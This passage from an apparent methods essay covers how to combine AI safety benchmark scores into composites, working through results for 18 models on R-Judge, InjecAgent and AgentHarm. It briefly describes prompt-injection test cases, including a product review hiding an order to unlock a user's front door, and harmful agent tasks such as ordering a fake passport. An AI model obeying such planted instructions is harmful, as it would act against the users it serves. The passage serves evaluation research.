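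A high correlation is a reason to consider merging two metrics, but it doesn't prove that they measure the same thing. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so about a fifth of the variance in each is unshared. Two metrics may also move together only because developers currently train for both. If the metrics represent separate harms to users, an evaluator can reasonably keep both and weight each by its importance.

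### What correlations across models leave open

Almost all of these results compare models, but the two-step index usually requires the dependence between metrics across the items, groups or users of one model. A correlation across models can't replace this, because the two can have opposite signs. Stricter models may refuse more harmless requests and comply with fewer harmful ones, while within each model both kinds of failure affect the same users.

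One published result may show this pattern. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16 per cent of benign statements about Jewish people, its highest over-refusal rate for any group. Its harmful compliance rate for hateful statements about them was 0.19 per cent, the second highest of 13 groups. The model therefore had some of its worst results on both metrics for the same group, which would lower the composite if ε is greater than β. However, the harmful compliance rate represents only about 20 harmful responses, so this is an illustration, not a firm finding.

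Al Hasan and Biswas's summary describes the opposite pattern, in which models overprotect prominent racial and religious groups but protect people with disabilities less well. This would be negative dependence across groups, but their table gives it little support. Airavata complied harmfully with 9 per cent of the hateful prompts about mental disability, but the other 21 models listed averaged 0.36 per cent. That is lower than the averages for prompts about Jewish people (0.39 per cent) and women (0.47 per cent). The average for physical disability was lower still, at 0.28 per cent.

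Related models are also not independent observations. Alibaba supplied 36 of the 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behaviour is more stable within families than between them. The effective sample is therefore smaller than the number of models. The correlation with OR-Bench-Hard would probably stay negative even after a large correction. If the 134 models carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the 95 per cent interval around −0.67 would still run from −0.86 to −0.32. Weaker correlations are less robust, and a correlation found in a small panel can disappear in a larger panel, as an example in the next section shows.

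Five of the 24 models that Deniz and colleagues tested on their new prompts were different sizes of Qwen 3.5. Each had a safety rate near 99 per cent and answered only about 80 per cent of the harmless prompts. These near-copies strengthen the negative correlation, but the correlation in the subset of 14 models, which includes only one of them, is still −0.78.

Using the same judge for several metrics can make them look dependent when they are not. If the judge marks down a certain style of answer, models that write in that style will lose points on every metric it grades, and the metrics will look positively related. Judging refusals can instead make metrics look negatively related. Many responses mix a warning with partial help, and a judge that tends to label them as refusals will raise a model's score on harmful prompts and lower it on harmless ones. The models that give the most of these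 responses will then appear to have the strongest trade-off between the two scores.

Dependence can also change over time. *BenchMIRT* uses only models from March 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained against many of the same benchmarks. Publishing a composite score may speed up this change. If the easiest way to raise the score is to make a model stricter, successive versions will refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and an earlier estimate of the dependence will no longer apply.

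### What to measure before using the band

An evaluator can test the assumption on a modest sample before relying on it. The following steps cover the problems above.

1. Choose the unit that the composite will use, and collect scores on every metric for a random sample of those units. With 200 independent units, an observed correlation below about −0.14 is significantly negative at the 95 per cent level.
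2. Make sure that higher is better on every metric, then look at each pair separately. Report the lowest correlation as well as the average.
3. Count the units that do badly on two metrics at once, and compare the count with what independence would imply. If 10 per cent of units fail one metric and 20 per cent fail another, independence implies that 2 per cent fail both. A clearly lower share is evidence of negative dependence, which a correlation can miss.
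4. Have a second judge from a different developer grade part of the sample. Then recalculate the correlations with a different judge for each metric. If a correlation changes substantially, the grading may be responsible for it.
5. If the units are models, repeat the calculation without each developer's models in turn, and without any extreme model.
6. Look for pairs with very high correlations and decide whether they represent one trait or two. Merge duplicates before setting the weights.
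7. Repeat the test for each major new version of a model, especially if its developer has trained it on one of the metrics.

If any pair of metrics is clearly negatively dependent, or the sample is too small to rule that out, the evaluator should replace the end of the band that assumes independence with the bound that holds under any dependence. If the sample is large enough to estimate the composite accurately, the evaluator can calculate the score directly from the joint results and doesn't need a band.

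## A composite for 18 models, compared with other ways of reporting

Joint results of this kind exist for AI agents, with models as the units. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on the same three agent-safety benchmarks. The models are no longer current, but each has a score on every metric, so readers can check each step of a composite built from those scores.

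### The three metrics

In *R-Judge*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2024) gave models written records of what an agent had done and asked whether the agent's actions were safe. Wang and colleagues used 571 of these records, 301 of them unsafe. The composite uses specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents against prompt injection, such as a product review with a hidden order to unlock the user's front door. The metric is robustness, the share of valid outputs in which the attack failed.

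*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) gives agents direct user requests for harmful tasks, such as ordering a fake passport. A grading program checks how much of each task the agent completes, and the safety score is 1 minus the average share completed.

The first two metrics overlap because 414 of the 569 records in the original R-Judge came from InjecAgent. They still measure different things, since R-Judge tests whether a model recognises an attack on another agent and InjecAgent tests whether it resists one itself. But the overlap means that how a model handles hidden instructions affects this composite more than a weight of one third suggests.

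### One score for each model

With a single row of averages for each model, only β and the weights matter. The last two columns use equal weights.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | β = 0 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.870 | 0.866 |
| Nova-Lite | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.860 | 0.857 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.750 | 0.740 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.743 | 0.736 |
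| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.717 | 0.678 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.713 | 0.699 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.713 | 0.696 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.697 | 0.673 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.693 | 0.683 |
| Nova-Pro | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.663 | 0.660 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.603 | 0.552 |
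| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.533 | 0.477 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.517 | 0.460 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.497 | 0.457 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.417 | 0.225 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.413 | 0.311 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.327 | 0.323 |

These three metrics rank the models far less consistently than the four categories of HELM AIR-Bench did. One model is at least as good as the other on all three metrics in only 46 of the 153 pairs, so the order within the other 107 depends on β or the weights. Even so, raising β from 0 to 1 reverses only seven pairs and leaves the top four models in the same order.

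In one of the reversals, GPT-4.1-nano leads GPT-4.1 by 0.717 to 0.693 on the arithmetic mean but trails it by 0.678 to 0.683 on the geometric mean. The smaller model resists hidden instructions better and correctly labels more of the safe records, but it completes more of the harmful tasks. The order changes at a β between 0.8 and 0.9, where GPT-4.1-nano's low AgentHarm score begins to outweigh its higher scores on the other two metrics.

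Its lead at β = 0 is also small given the precision of the data. A difference of 0.023 in the mean is equivalent to a difference of 0.07 on one metric. AgentHarm's part of the test had 44 tasks, so three more completed tasks would erase the lead.

Two other choices affect this pair more than β does. One is how to treat invalid outputs on InjecAgent, such as replies in the wrong format. Zhan and colleagues excluded these because they count as neither successful nor failed attacks. GPT-4.1-nano had 52 invalid outputs out of 300, compared with 20 for GPT-4.1. If all invalid outputs count as successful attacks, GPT-4.1 also leads at β = 0, by 0.673 to 0.662. Llama-3.1-8B produced only 116 valid outputs, so its robustness could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.74, depending on how the rest are counted.

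The other choice is how to score R-Judge. Specificity is the success rate on safe records only. GPT-4.1-nano recognised about 39 per cent of the unsafe records, while GPT-4.1 recognised about 91 per cent. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records. Using it instead of specificity at β = 0 moves GPT-4.1 from ninth place to third and GPT-4.1-nano from fifth to eleventh.

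### The 18 models as units

If the models are the units, the composite describes this small market instead of any one product. At β = 0, each model's combined score is the arithmetic mean of its metric scores. These combined scores average 0.633, and their EDE at ε = 1 is 0.613, so inequality between models lowers the composite by about 3 per cent.

| Metrics | Pairing | EDE | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
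| All three | comonotonic | 0.579 | 0.084 |
| All three | actual | 0.613 | 0.031 |
| All three | independent | 0.617 | 0.025 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | comonotonic | 0.598 | 0.065 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | independent | 0.619 | 0.031 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | actual | 0.622 | 0.027 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | countermonotonic | 0.637 | 0.004 |

With all three metrics, the actual index is inside the dependence band of 0.025 to 0.084, so an evaluator who had only the separate results would have published bounds that contain it. With InjecAgent and AgentHarm alone, the actual index is 0.027, which is below the band of 0.031 to 0.065 but within the bounds that hold under any dependence.

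The pairwise correlations explain the difference. R-Judge and InjecAgent have a correlation of 0.62, while each has a weak negative correlation with AgentHarm (−0.16 and −0.18). When all three metrics are in the composite, the positive correlation outweighs the two negative ones. A composite can therefore pass a check against the band even though two of its three pairs violate the band's assumption.

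### How little 18 models establish

These correlations are exact for the 18 models but may not hold for others. When Wang and colleagues had tested only seven models, the rank correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between treating safe behaviour fairly and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

Chance alone could easily have produced the first result. Among random sets of seven drawn from the 18 models, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation is uncertain even with all 18 models. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gives correlations ranging from −0.22 to +0.39. In a power calculation for related analyses, 18 models gave an estimated 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or stronger. Another early correlation, between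 R-Judge specificity and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also shrank as models were added, from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

The uncertainty comes from which models happened to be in the study, so more test items would not solve it. When Wang and colleagues resampled the items, the rankings of models on each of the three benchmarks barely changed.

The violation of the band is also fragile. Meta's three Llama models are among the four lowest scorers on InjecAgent, and two of them have some of the highest AgentHarm scores. Without these three models, the index for InjecAgent and AgentHarm is 0.021, compared with 0.018 under independence, so it no longer falls below the band.

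Yet the rank correlation between these two metrics is −0.33 across the 19 models that have both scores, and it stays negative when Wang and colleagues leave out any one developer. The index and the correlation differ because the index gives the most weight to models that do badly on both metrics, such as Mistral-Nemo, which scores 0.34 on one and 0.35 on the other.

### Faults in the metrics

A composite also inherits any fault in the metrics that go into it. R-Judge's official score is F1, the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and the share of unsafe records that it catches. Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, and its verdicts are correct as often as records are unsafe, which is 52.7 per cent of the time. Its F1 is

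2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

This beats five of the 21 models with valid R-Judge results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. In the original R-Judge paper, where 52.7 per cent of the records were also unsafe, the same program would have ranked second among 11 models, behind GPT-4o. The paper instead compared the models with random guessing, which scored 0.51.

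One of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B, behaves almost exactly like this program. It labelled 96 per cent of the safe records unsafe, and its F1 comes to about 0.70. o3-mini labelled only 3 per cent of them unsafe and has nearly the same F1, 0.702.

Specificity has the opposite fault, because a program that calls every record safe scores 1. Suppose this program, as an agent, always replies in the right format with a polite summary and never uses a tool. It never carries out an attacker's instruction or completes a harmful task, so it also scores about 1 on InjecAgent and AgentHarm. A program that does nothing useful would therefore have a composite of about 1 at any β, higher than all 18 models.

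AgentHarm contributes to this problem because, as Wang and colleagues note, it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored it this way because they wanted to know whether a jailbroken agent can still do real damage, and an agent that agrees to commit fraud but cannot manage it does less harm. However, a buyer could mistake a model that tries harmful tasks and fails for one that refuses them.

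Balanced accuracy only partly solves the problem. The useless program would score 0.5 on R-Judge and 1 on the other two benchmarks. At β = 0 this gives it a composite of 0.833, still ahead of the best real model, Nova-Lite, at 0.810. At β = 1 the program drops to 0.794 and Nova-Lite leads with 0.808. A higher β helps here because one of the program's scores is much lower than the others.

A better remedy is to add a usefulness metric, such as success on the harmless versions of AgentHarm's tasks. The useless program would complete none of these, so its composite would be zero when β is at least 1.

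The geometric composite in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) has different faults. It combines four sub-scores for 12 models after min-max scaling. Gemini-2.5-Pro scores 100, which means only that no other model in the group beat it on any sub-score. Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 0, as would any model that came last on even one sub-score. Two of the sub-scores also correlate at 0.996, so the composite counts the success rate of attacks twice. The paper acknowledges these faults and uses the composite only to describe each model's profile.

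### Alternatives to an Atkinson composite

An evaluator could report the same results in several other ways. Each needs different information and discards different information.

| Method | What it needs | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | readers who can weigh the metrics themselves | a ranking, for most pairs of models |
| Minimum thresholds | a defensible limit for each metric | differences between models on the same side of a limit |
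| Majority voting | only each metric's ranking of the models | the size of differences, and sometimes a consistent order |
| Average ranks | each metric's ranking and a fixed set of models | the size of differences, and stability when a model joins |
| Latent-trait score | many models with overlapping sets of results | performance unrelated to the main trait |
| Incentive-based weights | the social value, cost and noisiness of improvements | any extra penalty for a weak metric |
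| Atkinson composite | a common scale, β and ε, and ideally joint results | the reason a model scored low |

**Publishing the profile.** A developer deciding what to fix needs the separate scores. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) goes further and separates judgements that a single pass/fail label would merge. In a pilot, 36 of 54 language model outputs fully succeeded at the task and 46 complied with the policy. An output can do either without the other, and the two kinds of failure need different fixes. Reynolds does not regard the results as a basis for ranking vendors or for a general safety score.

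A profile is also better than a composite when readers have different priorities. A bank whose agents read customers' emails may care mostly about InjecAgent, while the operator of a public chatbot may care more about AgentHarm. But with a profile, buyers have to compare every pair of models themselves, and most pairs here have no clear winner.

Long profiles can also become unreadable. In *Metritocracy*, Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025) developed a way to shorten them without misrepresenting any model. The evaluator chooses a group size, such as 10. For every 10 metrics on which a model reaches a given rank, the shorter profile must then include at least one such metric. A model that ranks in the top two on 76 of 100 metrics, for example, must rank in the top two on at least seven in the shorter profile. This keeps models from losing their good results, but a model can still look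 better in the short profile than in the full one. The paper also gives a stricter condition that limits this, by keeping the share of metrics on which each model reaches each rank within a chosen margin of its share in the full profile.

**Minimum thresholds.** Setting a minimum for each metric is easy to explain and is the better choice for catastrophic failures, but a small change in the minimum can greatly change how many models pass. Seven of the 18 models pass with a minimum of 0.60 on all three metrics, but only o3-mini and Nova-Lite pass with a minimum of 0.65.

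Grading bands are less strict than a limit on each metric. Emmerson and colleagues convert their final scores into fixed bands, so a model's grade does not depend on which other models they tested. But bands applied after aggregation still let a good result on one metric offset a poor result on another, which a limit on each metric prevents.

**Majority voting** ranks one model above another if it does better on more metrics. The metrics don't need a common scale, which is an advantage with metrics such as expert grades and response times. But the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as happens with three of the 18 models.

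| Comparison | Winner | Metrics it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 | Claude-3-Haiku | InjecAgent (0.77 to 0.76), AgentHarm (0.81 to 0.61) |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 | R-Judge (0.86 to 0.62), AgentHarm (0.61 to 0.60) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude-3-Haiku | Qwen-2.5-72B | R-Judge (0.62 to 0.40), InjecAgent (0.92 to 0.77) |

Two of these wins depend on a difference of 0.01, which counts as much in a vote as DeepSeek-V3's lead of 0.46 over Claude-3-Haiku on R-Judge.

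*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cycles in Stanford's results for MMLU, which has 57 subjects. It compared models on accuracy and on measures such as running time and output length, and found at least one cycle in 51 subjects. That figure overstates how often voting fails, because the search covered many combinations of models and metrics, and one cycle was enough to count a subject. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, the majority vote gave a consistent ranking in 94 per cent.

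Consistency depends mostly on how much the metrics agree. The vote was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but in 81 per cent of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Larger sets of models also produced more cycles. Safety composites that include both refusal and helpfulness are more like the mix of accuracy and efficiency.

Gordienko and colleagues also identify patterns that rule out cycles. In one of them, the evaluator can arrange the models along a line, for instance from small to large, so that each metric has a single favourite point on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of metrics, majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking. If the results fit none of these patterns, they recommend three steps:

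1. Check the majority results directly, and publish the ranking if it is consistent.
2. If it isn't, look for one model that beats every other.
3. If there is none, publish the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it.

Among the 18 models, the procedure stops at the second step, because o3-mini beats each of the others on at least two metrics. A buyer who only wants the best model can choose o3-mini, even though no consistent ranking exists. Voting is therefore better than a composite when the metrics have no common scale and the user needs a winner more than a full ranking.

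**Average ranks.** Ranking the models on each metric and averaging the ranks avoids cycles, but the order of two models can depend on which others are included. When Claude-3-Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 are compared alone, Claude-3-Haiku has the better average rank, 1.33 to 1.67. When Qwen-2.5-72B and GPT-4.1 are added, DeepSeek-V3 has the better average, 2.33 to 2.67. The two added models rank between the original two on R-Judge, which widens DeepSeek-V3's lead on that metric from one place to three.

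Gordienko and colleagues found that adding a single model could reverse the order of two existing ones in 44 of the 57 subjects. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) added systems one at a time to a language-understanding leaderboard with 30 entries. The additions changed the order of the two original systems about eight times per run under average ranks, but never under arithmetic or geometric means. A single model's two-step composite is equally stable if the evaluator fixes the ends of each scale in advance. Average ranks seem unlikely to be better than an Atkinson composite for metrics that already share a scale.

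**Latent-trait scores.** A statistical model can estimate one underlying ability from many incomplete results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for general capability at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues placed all 179 models on one scale using only 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. An Atkinson composite cannot make up for missing scores in this way. Latent-trait scores are also better for tracking progress over many years, because new benchmarks can replace those that have become too easy.

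The drawback of this method is that it assumes one number describes a model's ability. Ho and colleagues accept that this is false but assume it for simplicity. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that requires interpreting images. The assumption is harder to defend for safety, where the study of 192 models found at least two separate traits. Wang and colleagues tested their results for common factors and found too little structure to support even one. In an exploratory analysis, AgentHarm pointed in the opposite direction from R-Judge, InjecAgent and general capability. Fitting a single trait to these results might therefore give a model a lower safety score for completing fewer harmful tasks.

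**Weights chosen for their incentives.** The methods above describe models as they are. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, instead ask which weights would lead developers to make the most valuable improvements. In their model, a benchmark designer publishes a weighted sum of scores, and a developer who dislikes risk decides how much to spend on raising it. With a single metric, the best weight is

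v = w × x / (x + r·s)

where w is the metric's value to society, x is how much the score improves for a given cost, s is the random variation in results and r is the developer's aversion to risk. Suppose two metrics are equally valuable and equally easy to improve, with w and x both equal to 1. If r·s is 0.25 for the first and 1 for the second, and the two don't interact, their weights are 0.8 and 0.5. The noisier metric gets less weight because a developer would hesitate to invest in a score that might not rise.

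For several metrics, the formula has the same structure but uses matrices:

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

M also describes whether work on one metric raises or lowers another, and Σ describes the noise. If there were no noise, or the developer didn't mind risk, the best weights would be the social values w, however hard the metrics were to improve.

This is the most ambitious alternative and the furthest from practical use. Haupt and colleagues estimated stand-ins for the three ingredients on capability benchmarks: value from workers' preferences, cost from a family of models with different amounts of training, and noise from repeated training runs. They found that fine-tuning on examples was the lowest-cost way to improve about half of the items. But they used small models, left safety out of the measure of value, and did not calculate a final set of weights. A safety evaluator would need to estimate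 value, cost and noise for each safety metric.

The approach is better than an Atkinson composite when the score is mainly meant to direct developers' effort and these estimates exist. It is less suitable for buyers because it gives a low weight to a serious danger that is expensive to reduce and noisy to measure. The formula also assumes a weighted sum (β = 0), so the weights are not guaranteed to be the best ones for a composite with a higher β.

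### What to publish beside a composite

A reader cannot reconstruct any of the choices above from the composite alone. An evaluator who publishes one should therefore include the following:

- **The units:** what they are, how many there are and how the evaluator chose them. If they are models, the report should state that the score describes a group of products.
- **The separate scores:** a table with every metric for every unit, or at least each metric's distribution if individual results are confidential. With pass/fail metrics, the number of units with each pattern of passes and failures is enough.
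- **The scales:** which raw result counts as 0 and which as 1, and the composite at two or more floor values if any zeros occurred.
- **The parameters and weights:** the reasons for β, ε and each weight, the date when the evaluator fixed them, and the ranking at several other values of β.
- **The average as well as the EDE:** the gap between them shows how much of the result is due to inequality.
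- **The dependence between metrics:** whether the evaluator observed it or assumed it, the lowest correlation between any two metrics, and the range of possible scores if the metrics were never measured together.
- **Invalid and missing results:** how many there were for each model, and the composite with all of them counted as failures and then as successes. This would have revealed that GPT-4.1-nano's lead over GPT-4.1 was insecure.
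- **Scores for trivial programs:** the composite of a program that always refuses, one that always complies and one that gives the same verdict every time. If any of them beats a real model, the evaluator should change the metrics before publishing.
- **The uncertainty:** a confidence interval for each composite from resampling the test items, and the ranking without each developer's models in turn if the evaluator draws conclusions about models in general.
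- **Versions and dates:** the exact models, benchmark releases and judges. Even the published description of R-Judge and its current files differ, with 569 records in one and 571 in the other.
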